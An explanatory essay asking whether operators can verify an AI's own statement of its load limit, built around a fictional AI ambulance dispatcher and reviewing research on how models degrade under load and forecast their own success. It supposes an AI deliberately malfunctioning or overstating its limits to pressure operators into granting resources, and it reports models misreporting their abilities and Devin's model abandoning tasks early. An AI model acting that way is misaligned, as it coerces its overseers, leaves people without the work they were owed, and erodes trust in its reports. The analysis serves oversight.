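# Can humans verify an AI's own statement of how much load it can safely carry?

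## What does an AI claim when it states a limit on safe operation?

An AI system may warn the people who depend on it that it will malfunction if it takes on more work, or that it needs more resources first. A lift also warns about load, using a weight sensor and a buzzer that sounds at a weight chosen by an engineer. An AI system can produce its warning as an ordinary English sentence with no known sensor behind it, so its users have to decide whether to believe it. To check the warning, they first need to know what it means.

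Many such systems are built around a language model, a program that takes in text and computes what text should come next, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once. Text outside the window has no effect on the output unless something puts it back in. An AI agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. The model outputs an instruction, such as a database query or a message to a driver, other software carries it out, the result goes back into the context window, and the model produces the next step. The model generates statements about itself by the same process as the rest of its text, and nothing in that process guarantees that they are based on a measurement.

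In a fictional example, an AI agent dispatches ambulances for a county. It reads the transcripts of emergency calls, ranks them, assigns a vehicle to each and follows the call until the patient reaches hospital. It handles 40 open calls at once. It tells its operators that it will start making mistakes above 50, and it asks for twice the computing capacity. The operators expect 70 open calls in a flood.

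### Fifty calls, at what failure rate?

*Load* is the amount of work that a system carries at once or in one run. Here it is the number of open calls, but it could also be the number of instructions, the length of the text to read or the hours of operation. One of these can rise without the others. Fifty calls with two-line transcripts are a lighter load than fifty calls from people who talk for ten minutes, so even a limit of 50 calls depends on some typical mix of calls.

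A *malfunction* is a failure that matters to the people who depend on the system. Sending an ambulance to the wrong address is a malfunction, but misspelling a street name in a log is not if the ambulance still reaches the right door. The operators have to settle the definition before testing begins, because afterwards it is too easy to reclassify awkward cases.

Suppose the AI dispatcher mishandles 1 call in 5,000 when 40 calls are open, 1 in 1,000 at 50, 1 in 400 at 60 and 1 in 100 at 70. Its limit depends on the error rate the county accepts. The limit is 50 if the county accepts 1 mishandled call in 1,000, 60 if it accepts 1 in 400, and 70 if it accepts 1 in 100. Taken literally, the statement that the AI will "start to err" above 50 is false whichever rate the county accepts, because the AI already errs at 40.

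The *true limit* is the largest number of open calls, L, at which the share of calls that end in a malfunction, f(L), is no more than the share that users accept, a. This assumes that failures only become more common as load rises. The *stated limit* is the load above which the AI says it will malfunction. An AI might conceivably estimate f by examining itself, but it cannot find a that way, because a is a decision about how much risk callers should bear. The county has to make that decision, and until it does, a stated limit of 50 is neither true nor false.

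### Two claims and two errors

With the accepted rate fixed at 1 in 1,000, the AI's sentence contains two claims, and an operator could reasonably accept one and doubt the other. "I am safe up to 50" means that f(L) stays within that rate at every load up to 50. "I am not safe above 50" means that f(L) exceeds it at loads such as 51, 60 and 70.

The county already has some evidence about safety from its records of the 40 calls the system carries every day, but it needs a lot of such evidence. A system that mishandled 1 call in 100, ten times the accepted rate, would still get through 100 calls without a malfunction about 37 per cent of the time (0.99 to the power of 100). The daily records contain no evidence about 60 calls, so to support the claim that the system fails above 50, someone has to put it, or a copy of it, under a load it does not normally meet. A few malfunctions in a hundred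 calls would then be enough to show that the rate had gone over 1 in 1,000, though it is harder to say what passing or failing such a test proves. The request for twice the capacity adds the claim that computing capacity is what runs short, which could be wrong even if the AI is right about 50.

An AI's stated limit can be too low or too high. A *claim set too low* means that the AI could safely carry more than it says, which is the same as overstating its needs. A *claim set too high* means that the AI fails at loads it says it can carry. A low claim costs some money, and it also does harm whenever the work the AI turns down has to go somewhere else.

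Suppose that the flood brings 1,000 calls, with 70 open at a time, and that the extra capacity has not arrived. If the operators believe the limit of 50, they leave about 714 calls with the AI and send the other 286 to human dispatchers, who have only telephones and a wall map and mishandle 1 call in 50 under these conditions. On average, the AI mishandles 0.7 calls and the dispatchers mishandle 5.7, for a total of 6.4. If the AI could in fact have carried 70 open calls at 1 malfunction in 1,000, it would have mishandled an average of one call, so the low claim led to more than five additional mishandled emergencies. If the operators do buy the extra capacity in time, taxpayers pay for machines that the county did not need.

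An AI can also overstate its limit. If the true limit is 50 but the AI states 70, the operators give it every call. At 1 malfunction in 100 calls, the flood produces ten malfunctions, compared with 6.4 if the operators had known the true limit. This error also harms callers, and it affects all of them because the higher failure rate applies to every open call, not only the last twenty.

If the AI states too high a limit, the resulting malfunctions appear in its own record. When the stated limit is too low, the operators never let the load pass 50, so the AI's record stays clean and the extra malfunctions appear under the human dispatchers' names. As long as the operators keep to that limit, they get no evidence that the AI could safely carry more.

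### Report, prediction or announcement

So far we have assumed that the failure rate is a fixed property of the machine. On that assumption, "I will malfunction above 50" could be a report of something measured or a prediction from self-knowledge. It is a report if the system ran at 55 calls last winter, the malfunctions were logged, and the AI is passing on the result. It is a prediction if nobody has run the system at 55 but something in the AI's workings tracks how close it is to failing. An operator can check a report by finding the log. A prediction has no such log, so the operator has to check how often the AI's earlier predictions about itself came true.

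The sentence may also be a statement of what the AI will choose to do, since "will" can express an intention as well as a forecast. "Choose" need not imply consciousness. The AI chooses in this sense if its failure rate at 60 calls depends on something besides the load and the available resources, in particular on whether the operators grant the request. This reading is worth taking seriously because there is evidence that some models output "cannot" where "will not" would be accurate.

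Philosophers and game theorists have studied this ambiguity in human speakers as the difference between warnings and threats. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, defined a threat as a statement that you will respond to the other side's misbehavior by doing something you would plainly prefer not to do when the time came. A householder who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, since he would have reason to call them anyway. If he says he will shoot, he is making a threat. Anderson, in *On the Immorality of Threatening*, says that someone who threatens you creates a situation by speaking, whereas someone who tells you that a third person plans to beat you up reports a situation that exists independently of him.

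For the dispatcher, the same words could be a warning or a threat. They are a warning if the system would fail at 60 calls regardless of what anyone decided about its capacity, and a threat if it would fail at 60 only because failing would penalize a refusal.

Robert Nozick's 1969 essay on coercion helps separate threats from warnings, which are easy to confuse here. His example is an employer who tells workers that the firm will close if they vote for a union. *Coercion* (2026), a university course handout on the essay, sets out four versions. An employer who would rather stay in business, but commits to closing in order to deter the vote, is making a threat. So is one who is indifferent and announces the closure to deter the vote. An employer who would prefer to close after a union victory, and says so only to inform, is giving a warning. In the disputed version, the employer would close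 anyway and says so truthfully, but does it to swing the vote. Nozick compares this case to a teacher who tells a lazy student that he is going to fail. The teacher wants to change the student's behaviour but would fail the work regardless, and Nozick's intuition is that she has not threatened anyone.

The disputed version matters most for AI. The dispatcher's limit of 50 may be real even if it states the limit to get more capacity, because a system can have a motive for speaking without having a motive for failing. An operator who discovers the motive for speaking therefore can't conclude that the statement is false. The statement would be a threat if the malfunction itself were motivated.

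However, Schelling saw that someone can remove his own freedom to back down before he speaks. This changes the facts, so the message that follows is in effect a warning. Software can do this easily. Suppose the dispatcher, or an engineer at the company that sells it, has installed a rule that drops every call after the fiftieth. The system now does fail above 50 calls, and a test would show it every time. But the limit comes from the rule, so it is useful to ask who installed it and whether the operators can remove it.

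An announcement changes what verification has to establish. For a report or a prediction, the operators need to learn f(L), which stays fixed while they study it. An announcement has no single f(L), because the failure rate at 60 calls depends on whether the county grants the capacity. The two outcomes the county is likely to see are also consistent with either a warning or a threat. If the county refuses and the system fails in the flood, the AI may have warned accurately or carried out a threat. If the county pays and the system copes, the capacity may have helped, or the AI may have performed well because it got what it asked for. To tell a warning from a threat, the operators need a situation in which the resources the AI has differ from what its information says it has.

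American labour law has dealt with both threats and false warnings. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *NLRB v. Gissel Packing Co* (1969), one of the employers had told its workers that a "strike-happy" union would probably force the plant to shut. The court held that an employer may predict the effects of a union only if the prediction rests on objective fact and concerns "demonstrably probable consequences beyond his control", or if it conveys a decision to close that management has already made. This employer's prediction failed that test because the union had not yet presented any demands, and the company admitted that it had no basis for blaming unions for other closures in the area. Applying that ruling, the First Circuit's *National Labor Relations Board v. C. J. Pearson Co* (1969) identified two kinds of improper prediction. In one, the speaker would deliberately inflict the harm. In the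 other, the harm is outside the speaker's control and no objective evidence makes it likely. An AI's stated limit can go wrong in the same two ways, since the AI might malfunction deliberately above the limit or have no evidence that a malfunction is likely. These rulings concern employers' speech and have no legal force for AI, but operators could reasonably ask for the facts behind the number and for what, besides load, the malfunction depends on.

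Whether a demand counts as a threat also depends on what the other side was entitled to expect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* explains that theorists commonly compare a proposal with a baseline, the normal course of events. A threat leaves the recipient worse off than the baseline, and an offer does not. If the county bought a system for 40 calls, "70 calls for twice the capacity" is an offer. If it bought a system for 70 calls on the present machines, and those machines are adequate, the same proposal withholds something the county had already bought. Nozick noticed that what usually happens can differ from what ought to happen. A slave owner who beats a slave daily and proposes to skip a day in return for some service is proposing something better than what usually happens, yet he is plainly threatening the slave. If a dispatcher has never carried more than 40 calls,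 a baseline based on what usually happens will be low, which is a good reason to write down the required load when buying the system.

### Why dependence gets in the way

Anderson observes that most threats ought to defeat themselves, because they give the other person notice and time to prepare. They work when the recipient is vulnerable and cannot easily deflect, evade or disable what is coming. The county is in that position whether or not the AI is threatening anything. The obvious test of whether a stated limit is a bluff is to refuse the request and see what happens at 60 calls, with another system ready as a backup. A county with only one dispatch system has no backup, so running this test on live calls would mean experimenting on patients. It also cannot take the system out of service for a week of trials.

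Joan McGregor's account of coercion, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, makes dependence central to bargaining power. The weaker party has no alternative partner, and the stronger party can influence whether some serious evil befalls the weaker one. Both conditions hold here, even if the AI is entirely honest. Dependence also affects how people hear such a statement. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that employees, because their living depends on the employer, pick up implications that a more disinterested listener would dismiss. Operators with a flood season ahead may likewise hear a pointless request as urgent or mistake an honest forecast for an ultimatum.

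The AI may also have information about its own state that the operators lack, or it may have none and produce a confident number anyway, and the two cases can look alike from outside. People who bargain with each other often fill such gaps by imagining themselves in the other's place. Schelling doubted that this works even between humans if they differ enough. The father of a kidnapped boy, for example, will not learn much by asking what ransom he himself would have settled for. The method is even weaker for guessing what a trained program aims at, if it aims at anything. Schelling also explained why talk is weaker evidence than action. A move in a game can leave the player worse off or close off his options, so it carries information that mere speech does not. The dispatcher gave up nothing by producing its sentence about 50 calls, and a system whose true limit was 45 or 90 could have produced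 the same sentence.

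## How do AI systems fail as load is added?

The dispatcher very probably has a limit, whether it is 45 calls or 90. Researchers have repeatedly given language models more and more to do at once, and the models eventually made more mistakes. How the mistakes increase varies by model and by kind of load, which matters a great deal to a county that has records for 40 open calls and wants to know how the dispatcher would handle 70.

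Suppose the operators have somehow measured two failure rates, 1 mishandled call in 5,000 at 40 open calls and 1 in 1,000 at 50. If every ten extra calls add the same amount to the rate, it will be about 1 in 385 at 70 calls. If every ten extra calls multiply the rate by five, as the last ten did, it will be 1 in 40. Over a flood of 1,000 calls, the first rate would mean about 3 mishandled emergencies and the second 25. The dispatcher's actual rate at 70 calls, 1 in 100, lies between the two guesses. The two measurements also can't show whether a system breaks down suddenly somewhere above 50 calls.

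### More instructions at once

A dispatch system works under standing instructions, such as sending the nearest free vehicle or never sending a crew without a defibrillator to a cardiac arrest. A real county could easily have dozens. In 2025 Jaroslawicz and colleagues tested how many instructions a model can follow at once. Their benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), IFScale, requires a model to write a business report containing every word on a list. They tested 20 models on lists of 10 to 500 words. Kutomanov's review of such work, *Instruction Capacity* (2026), reports that even the best model included only 68 per cent of the words when there were 500. Most errors on the longest lists were omissions.

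Performance fell in three ways. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro showed a threshold decline. They were almost flawless up to a critical number of words, then got worse quickly and became erratic. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined linearly, losing about the same amount with each addition. GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout declined exponentially, losing a roughly constant fraction of their remaining performance with each addition, so they fell fastest at the start.

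An exponential decline gives early warning because errors are already common at modest loads. A threshold decline is the hardest to predict from ordinary operation. An operator would see months of clean records at 40 calls whether the threshold was at 45 or at 90. The two threshold models named above are reasoning models, which generate written working before they answer. Most leading models now do the same, but they may not all decline in this way.

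Kutomanov, an independent researcher, objects that IFScale measures more than load. The model has to work every word into a coherent report, because reports that merely list the words are rejected, and writing coherently also gets harder as the list grows. He therefore built a more mechanical task. The model receives a text of unrelated words and a list of rules, each replacing one word with another, and has to copy the text with the replacements made. The rules do not interfere with one another, and a program can check every replacement. He ran the task on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024, in 2,958 requests with up to 256 rules and texts of up to 10,240 words.

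GPT-4o mini could handle about 37 or 38 rules while getting 95 per cent of the replacements right. Kutomanov measures performance in logits, the logarithm of the odds of success, so a 50 per cent chance is 0 logits and a 95 per cent chance is 2.94. Under the easiest conditions the model starts at 18.81. Because some requests are harder than others, a typical request must stay at 4.97 for the average to be 95 per cent, so the model can lose 13.84 logits. Each added rule lowers performance a little by making the list longer and more by standing late in it. The losses reach the limit at around the 37th rule, with about 11 logits lost to late places on the list and only about 2.2 to its length.

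The task is easiest when the text is short and few words need replacing. When every word needs replacing, the same budget is enough for only 18 or 19 rules. A limit of 37 rules therefore depends on the kind of text, much as a limit of 50 calls depends on the mix of callers.

### What 95 per cent correct amounts to

Suppose that a model keeps each of 37 rules with probability 0.95, and that breaking one rule doesn't affect its chance of breaking another. The probability that it keeps all 37 is 0.95 to the power of 37, or about 0.15, so it breaks at least one rule in about 85 requests out of 100. To keep every rule in 95 requests out of 100, it would have to keep each one with probability 0.9986. This example does not describe GPT-4o mini, because Kutomanov's capacity is a budget for the whole list, not the length at which each replacement succeeds 95 per cent of the time.

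Errors on separate instructions are sometimes roughly independent. Harada and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, gave models the same tasks with different numbers of instructions, up to ten, and used a program to check whether each instruction was followed. By Kutomanov's account, GPT-4o followed each of ten instructions about 85 per cent of the time and all ten 21 per cent of the time. If the errors were independent, it would follow all ten about 20 per cent of the time (0.85 to the power of 10). When another language model marked the answers instead of a program, the share that passed on all ten rose from 21 to 66 per cent, so a poor scoring method can greatly change the apparent limit.

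In Kutomanov's own experiment, errors were far from independent. In 995 of the 2,958 requests, about a third, GPT-4o mini skipped lines, merged them, or stopped before the end of the text. He counted every replacement after that point as wrong, so one slip produced about 180 recorded errors on average. An AI dispatcher could fail in the same way if it slipped by one line in its list of open calls and sent each ambulance to the next caller's address.

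A 95 per cent average can therefore come from very different patterns of failure. A model that follows all 37 rules in 19 requests out of 20, and breaks all of them in the other, has this average. A model that breaks one or two rules in every request can have the same average, though it never follows all 37 at once. For the county, 1 malfunction in 1,000 calls could mean an occasional misdirected ambulance, or a long period without errors followed by the loss of 70 open calls at once. The second is much worse because human dispatchers can correct one misdirected ambulance but not 70 in the same hour. Failures of this kind also take more testing to find.

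These collapses also went from rare to normal over a small range of loads. In Kutomanov's fitted formula, each doubling of the text multiplies the odds of losing the place by about 11. If one word in four needs replacing, the estimated chance of a collapse is roughly 1 per cent for a text of 500 words, 13 per cent for 1,000, 63 per cent for 2,000 and 95 per cent for 4,000. Someone who tested only 500-word texts would have thought the system nearly perfect. For a given length of text and share of words to replace, the number of rules made no difference to the collapses, so a tester who added only rules would also have missed them.

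Kutomanov (2026), in *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load*, rescored these answers by matching them to the source text by content instead of by line number. At most 16 per cent of the failures originally counted were wrong replacements made in the right place. In the rest, either the model had lost its place or the old scoring method had misread an answer whose lines had shifted. For example, if the model repeated three lines and then carried on correctly, the old method marked the displaced lines as wrong.

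He also stopped giving capacities at the 95 per cent level because they depended too heavily on a statistical choice. One of GPT-4o mini's capacities came out as either 5,071 words or 1.9 words, depending on the number of rules at which he estimated how much requests vary in difficulty. He now uses the 50 per cent level, which avoids this problem, though he concedes that 50 per cent is far from working quality. The county needs to know the load at which 99.9 per cent of calls go right, which is far above the level where the measurement is most stable.

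The same study compares seven models, most of them small:

| Model | Rules at which correct execution falls to 50% | Words of answer at which correct execution falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36.4 | 18,382 (projected) |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 34.3 | 842 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 23.5 | 169,628 (projected) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 18.8 | 4,524 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 17.0 | 39,459 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 14.6 | 932 |
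| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 10.0 | 197 |

GPT-4o mini, the oldest model, has the highest estimate for number of rules, so newer models do not necessarily carry more. The two columns also rank the models differently. Nemotron 3 Nano Omni is near the top for number of rules but near the bottom for answer length. A limit measured in one unit of load is therefore a poor guide to the limit in another.

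Some failures became rarer as load increased. For example, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite lost its place less often in longer texts. The definition of the true limit assumes that failures only become more common as load rises. This is usually right, but a tester should check it.

### Many items in one request

Fifty open calls are more like fifty separate items that each need similar treatment than like fifty rules. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) studied this kind of load in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*. They tested 16 models on eight simple jobs, such as judging whether a film review is positive or identifying the language of a sentence. For most jobs, each request contained between 2 and 2,000 items. The model had to return a total, such as the number of positive reviews. The researchers used only items that every model had got right individually,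 so difficult items could not explain the failures.

All the models got slightly worse between about 20 and 100 items, got noticeably worse above 200, and nearly collapsed beyond 1,000. At 2,000 items, every model succeeded less than 20 per cent of the time. GPT-5 did best, averaging 82 per cent over all tasks and sizes, compared with 80 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 60 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three are much newer than GPT-4o mini. Developers have since released stronger models, so the point of collapse has probably moved.

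This score can collapse even if the models judge each item as accurately as before, because a total is either exactly right or wrong. A model that judged each item with 99.9 per cent accuracy, however many there were, and made independent errors would get every item right 95 per cent of the time with 50 items, 82 per cent with 200, 37 per cent with 1,000 and 14 per cent with 2,000. This is fairly close to the decline that Chen and colleagues observed.

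However, scattered slips at that rate would produce only about two wrong items in a list of 2,000. When Chen and colleagues asked for an answer on each item as well as the total, Grok 4 Fast got an average of 117 items wrong in each failed run, while Gemini 2.5 Flash got only five or six wrong. So some models fail on many items at once and others on only a few, and a score that records only whether the total was right cannot distinguish them. The set-up may also have caused part of the collapse, because the researchers capped each answer at 20,000 tokens. At 2,000 items, that leaves ten tokens per item for both the working and the answer.

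Length does not seem to explain most of the decline, even though more items usually mean more text. When the researchers padded every item with irrelevant sentences, the average length rose from 136 tokens to 326, but the success rate for a given number of items hardly changed. Success correlated at −0.61 with the number of items and −0.37 with the length of the text, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none. The correlation with length almost vanished when they held the number of items fixed. They did not test extremely long inputs, where length might matter more.

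This suggests that stating the dispatcher's limit in calls makes sense. The county might also be able to raise the limit by giving the AI its calls in smaller batches, though Chen and colleagues did not test this remedy.

The models' answers rarely warned that the load was too high. In 171 of 4,620 runs, a model left out some items, almost always when there were 500 or more. Only 27 of those answers suggested splitting the work into batches.

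### Longer texts and advertised windows

Outside researchers have shown that the amount of text a model can use may be smaller than the context window its developer advertises. A simple test is to hide one sentence, the "needle", in a long text and ask the model to find it. In 2024 Hsieh and colleagues published RULER, a benchmark that adds harder tasks with several needles, chains of facts to follow and information to combine. According to Kutomanov, almost all of the 17 models tested could find a single needle flawlessly. All of them had advertised windows of at least 32,000 tokens, but only half performed satisfactorily on the full set of tasks at that length.

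In the needle test, a model can often find the needle because the question repeats some of its words. A caller with chest pain, for example, is easier to find if he said "chest pain" than if he said that an elephant was sitting on him. NoLiMa, another benchmark, removed this shortcut and tested 13 models with advertised windows of at least 128,000 tokens. At 32,000 tokens, 11 of them scored less than half of what they had scored on short texts. GPT-4o held up better than most, but it still fell from 99.3 per cent to 69.7.

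These models and their scores are now out of date, but the episode is a useful precedent. Outsiders corrected the developers' published limit without seeing inside the models, using only longer and longer texts with known answers. The software did accept 128,000 tokens, as advertised, but a buyer who took that figure as the length at which the model still worked well would have overestimated how much it could handle.

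Wang, Min and Zou (2026), in *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs*, tried to find the exact text length at which one model's answers become sharply worse. They asked Qwen2.5-7B, an older and fairly small open model with a context window of about 128,000 tokens, questions about 1,000 texts of different lengths. They scored the answers with F1, which measures how much an answer overlaps with the correct one on a scale from 0 to 1. The average score fell from 0.556 for texts that filled 40 per cent of the window to 0.302 at 50 per cent, and it did not recover at greater lengths. The researchers advise users to stay below 40 per cent, or about 51,200 tokens.

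The exact threshold is somewhat uncertain. The short and long texts come from different collections. Performance falls within the long texts, so the change of collection cannot be the only cause, but longer stories may be harder for reasons other than length. The paper places the short texts at 5 to 10 per cent of the context window, yet gives their average length as about 1,000 tokens, which is less than 1 per cent of it. Five methods of locating the threshold all gave a figure near 43 per cent, but four of them were limited to peaks between 30 and 60 per cent. The evidence that this model did much worse with its window more than half full is stronger than the evidence for a threshold at 43.2 per cent.

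Length seems to have hurt Qwen2.5-7B far more than it hurt the models that Chen and colleagues tested with padded items. The tasks may explain the difference. A model can judge one film review without the others, but it may have to connect distant passages to answer a question about a novel. A call in which the caller gives an address in the first minute and mentions the decisive symptom in the tenth is more like the novel task.

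### Longer runs

A dispatcher also runs for hours, and its context window fills up with finished calls, old instructions and its own earlier output unless something clears it. Long runs have been studied less than single requests, but the evidence suggests that running time itself adds to the load.

Gamage (2026), whose work Kutomanov reviews, gave the model Mistral Large 3 rules of behaviour before a long dialogue. The model followed 73 per cent of the prohibitions at the fifth turn but only 33 per cent at the sixteenth, though it still carried out the required actions 100 per cent of the time. If a dispatch AI failed this way, an operator who checked only that ambulances kept going out could miss that it had stopped following the rule about crews without defibrillators.

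In long runs, earlier errors can also lead to later ones. In another experiment that Kutomanov describes, Amit and colleagues studied long answers that a program could check. When 15 per cent of the earlier part was wrong, only about half of what followed was right. Laban and colleagues had models make a long series of edits to documents and found that about 80 per cent of the damage came from rare but severe failures. Because these failures are rare, a short trial could easily include none of them.

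Perhaps the closest experiment to the dispatcher's job is Switch-SWE, in which Chang and colleagues made programming agents switch between unfinished tasks. Switching lowered the share of tasks solved by 11.5 percentage points on average. Two recent models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, solved 49 and 48 per cent of tasks without switching, but 43 and 34.5 per cent with it. Similarly, two dispatch systems with identical records at 40 calls could perform differently at 70.

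Repeating instructions can reverse some of this decline. In a test that Kutomanov reports, Epstein and colleagues asked three models questions about images over 20 turns, adding requirements for the form of the answers along the way. The share of requirements that the models met fell from 81 per cent at the first turn to 64 per cent at the last. Repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised the share by an average of 22 percentage points. Part of the decline therefore came from the models' difficulty in finding instructions scattered through the conversation.

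Doubling the computing capacity, as the dispatcher requested, would not by itself stop it from forgetting rules, getting totals wrong or losing its place. A shortage of capacity typically makes requests wait in a queue, so the answers come late, but these other errors can occur within a single request on a machine with plenty of spare capacity. The extra machines would help with them only if the operators used the machines differently, for instance by dividing the calls among several copies of the AI. If the dispatcher fails above 50 calls because it loses track of them, the county could double the capacity and still have a limit of 50.

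## Does an AI know its own limit?

An AI with no reason to mislead anyone can still be wrong about itself, so the dispatcher's figure of 50 calls may have little to do with how it fails. Researchers have asked models to forecast their own success, running time and use of resources, then compared the forecasts with the results. The forecasts are usually better than guesses, but many are badly wrong, some too high and others too low. Any deliberate distortion would be in addition to these honest errors.

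### Where the number could come from

A language model learns mostly from text that people wrote before it existed. That text contains a lot about human dispatchers and a little about older AI systems, but nothing about this model handling emergency calls in this county. The AI dispatcher might output "50" because a manual for human control rooms mentions 50.

A second possible source is a counter. The software around the model can put the number of open calls, the tokens used or the time of day into the context window. Garikaparthi (2026) points out in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* that a model has read how long tasks take people and may receive the current time, but has no access to its own speed or to the time that passes while it generates an answer. Writing 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip and 20 on a home computer, and nothing in the prompt shows which one the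 model is running on. Similarly, a counter showing 40 open calls doesn't show how close the dispatcher is to its limit.

The model can also use results from earlier in the session. If the operators report that three ambulances went to the wrong address in the last hour, the AI dispatcher has reason to make a more pessimistic forecast. But this works only if someone reports the errors, and only until the software clears those reports from the model's context window.

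Finally, the model might have some access to its own internal states. Its computation may change when it is losing track of calls, and it may be able to describe some of that change, as a tired person can. This would be the most useful source for the county because it could give a warning before any ambulance went astray. It is also the hardest to demonstrate, because a model that has learned which questions people find hard could give the same answers without detecting anything about itself.

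### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose the dispatcher forecasts its chance of getting through each of five practice floods without a malfunction.

| Practice flood | Forecast of success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | Success |
| B | 90% | Success |
| C | 85% | Failure |
| D | 80% | Success |
| E | 75% | Failure |

*Calibration* is the match between the success rates a system predicts for itself and those it achieves. The dispatcher's forecasts average 85 per cent, but it succeeds in only three floods out of five, or 60 per cent, so it is overconfident by 25 percentage points. A fuller check would test each forecast level separately, such as whether the dispatcher succeeds nine times out of ten when it forecasts 90 per cent, but that takes far more than five floods.

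*Discriminatory power* is the ability to give higher forecasts to tasks that will succeed than to those that will fail. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half. Three successes and two failures make six pairs. The success has the higher forecast in all of them except D against C, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect forecaster scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0.5.

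A system can have one of these qualities without the other. If the operators subtract 25 points from every forecast, the average becomes correct but the AUROC stays at 0.83. A dispatcher that forecast 60 per cent every time would also have the right average, but its AUROC would be 0.5, so its forecasts would not help anyone decide which floods to trust it with.

To state its limit accurately, an AI must both rank loads correctly by risk of failure and predict the correct failure rate at each load. With the failure rates from the earlier example, the true limit is 50 calls. Suppose the AI ranks the loads perfectly but predicts only a tenth of the true failure rate at each. At 70 calls it will predict 1 malfunction in 1,000, which the county accepts, so it will state a limit of 70. If it instead predicts five times the true rate, it will state a limit of 40.

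### Coding tasks, contracts and running forecasts

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested both qualities on programming work. They began with 1,140 short Python tasks and models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families. Each model read a task and estimated the probability that it would solve it in a single attempt, then attempted it in a separate session. The prompt for the estimate included a warning that wrongly predicting success could lead to a very serious mistake.

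Every model was overconfident. Most still had an AUROC above 0.5, meaning their forecasts separated the tasks they could do from the ones they couldn't better than chance. Newer and larger models were generally no better at forecasting their own success, although the Claude models became less overconfident and better at telling these tasks apart as their general ability rose. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning because a reasoning model could otherwise solve the task before giving its forecast.

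Next they tested whether experience helps. They offered each model nine contracts in a row, each for one Python task. The model could decline a contract or accept it, earning a dollar for correct code and losing a dollar for incorrect code. It learned the result of every contract it accepted, and the whole history stayed in its context window. The researchers also told it in the prompt that earlier failures were a sign of overconfidence. They ran 512 sequences, which covered every possible order of solvable and unsolvable tasks.

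Half the contracts were for tasks the model could solve, so accepting all of them would earn nothing on average, the same as declining all of them. A model that accepted every solvable task and declined the rest would earn an average of 50 cents per contract. One that accepted 70 per cent of the solvable tasks and 30 per cent of the others would earn 20 cents (half of 0.7 minus half of 0.3).

GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet became much choosier and was accepting about half the contracts by the fifth, so its profit rose. Its AUROC did not improve, which means it had become more cautious in general but no better at telling the two kinds of task apart. Several other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience, but every model remained overconfident, even after failing about half the time.

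The test was easier than real work in one respect, because almost all its tasks were ones that every model had solved or every model had failed. This left out the borderline tasks, where an operator most needs a good forecast. The experiment still gives some reason to take the stated percentages seriously, because each model's decisions to accept or decline tasks closely followed its own forecasts. Those decisions were sensible given the forecasts, although the forecasts were too high.

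In the last experiment, ten OpenAI and Claude models fixed bugs in real software, on tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Each model could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command or a test. After every call, it received a message with the number of calls it had used and a request for the probability that it would succeed. Under the instructions, accurate forecasts mattered more than success.

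Most models' forecasts did not improve as they became familiar with the task. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. Only four of the ten models distinguished successes from failures significantly better after submitting their work than after the first tool call. The Sonnet models' forecasts rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which improved their AUROC at first. But their forecasts also gradually rose on tasks they went on to fail, and by the later steps their AUROC had fallen below its starting value. Reasoning models were no better than the others, and sometimes worse.

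This is worrying for the county because a dispatcher six hours into a flood, like these models, has a counter and plenty of recent experience. Its assurance that it is coping could be less reliable than the one it gave at the start.

The newest models in these experiments, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now old. In a 2026 comparison of two programming agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 still overrated their finished work by about 20 per cent on average. Of the next models, GPT-5.6 Sol gave itself scores in the mid-90s for several runs that earned less than 50, while Opus 5 underrated most of its runs, typically by more than 10 per cent. However, the researchers had also begun asking for the score in a separate message after the work was done, and such a message may itself suggest that something went wrong.

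Earlier work had found some evidence that models understate what they can do. Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025), in *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, note that a language model cannot run itself on a question to see what it would answer, so it has to estimate. They showed 15 models about 1,000 requests, some of them harmful, and asked each model whether it would answer. For nearly all the models, most of the wrong predictions were that the model would refuse a request it then answered.

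Ezra and colleagues also asked each model to write a question that it would probably get wrong. Nearly all of them wrote questions that they then answered correctly. A small Llama model wrote "What is the capital of France?" and explained that it might choose Berlin. This is weaker evidence of poor self-knowledge than it looks, because each model also had to supply the correct answer, which pushed it towards questions it could answer. In a better test, each model sorted four exam questions from easiest to hardest for itself. Larger models put about 70 per cent of the pairs in the right order and smaller ones about 60 per cent, where guessing would give 50. So the models could roughly judge which questions were difficult for them, much as in the coding experiments.

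### Running out of room

The closest real parallel to the dispatcher's warning appears in *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) by Cognition, which sells the AI programming agent Devin. When Cognition's engineers put Claude Sonnet 4.5 into Devin, they noticed that the model took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it judged that its context window was nearly full, even if plenty of room remained. It consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, though its estimates were very precise. Engineers call this pattern "context anxiety", but the name is not evidence that the model feels anything.

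An instruction at the start of the prompt did not stop the behaviour, so the engineers added another at the end. They then found a neater solution, which was to switch on a version of the model with a window of 1 million tokens but cap its use at 200,000 in their own software. The model went back to working normally. It appeared to have more room, but Devin still used no more than 200,000 tokens, so extra room can't explain the improvement.

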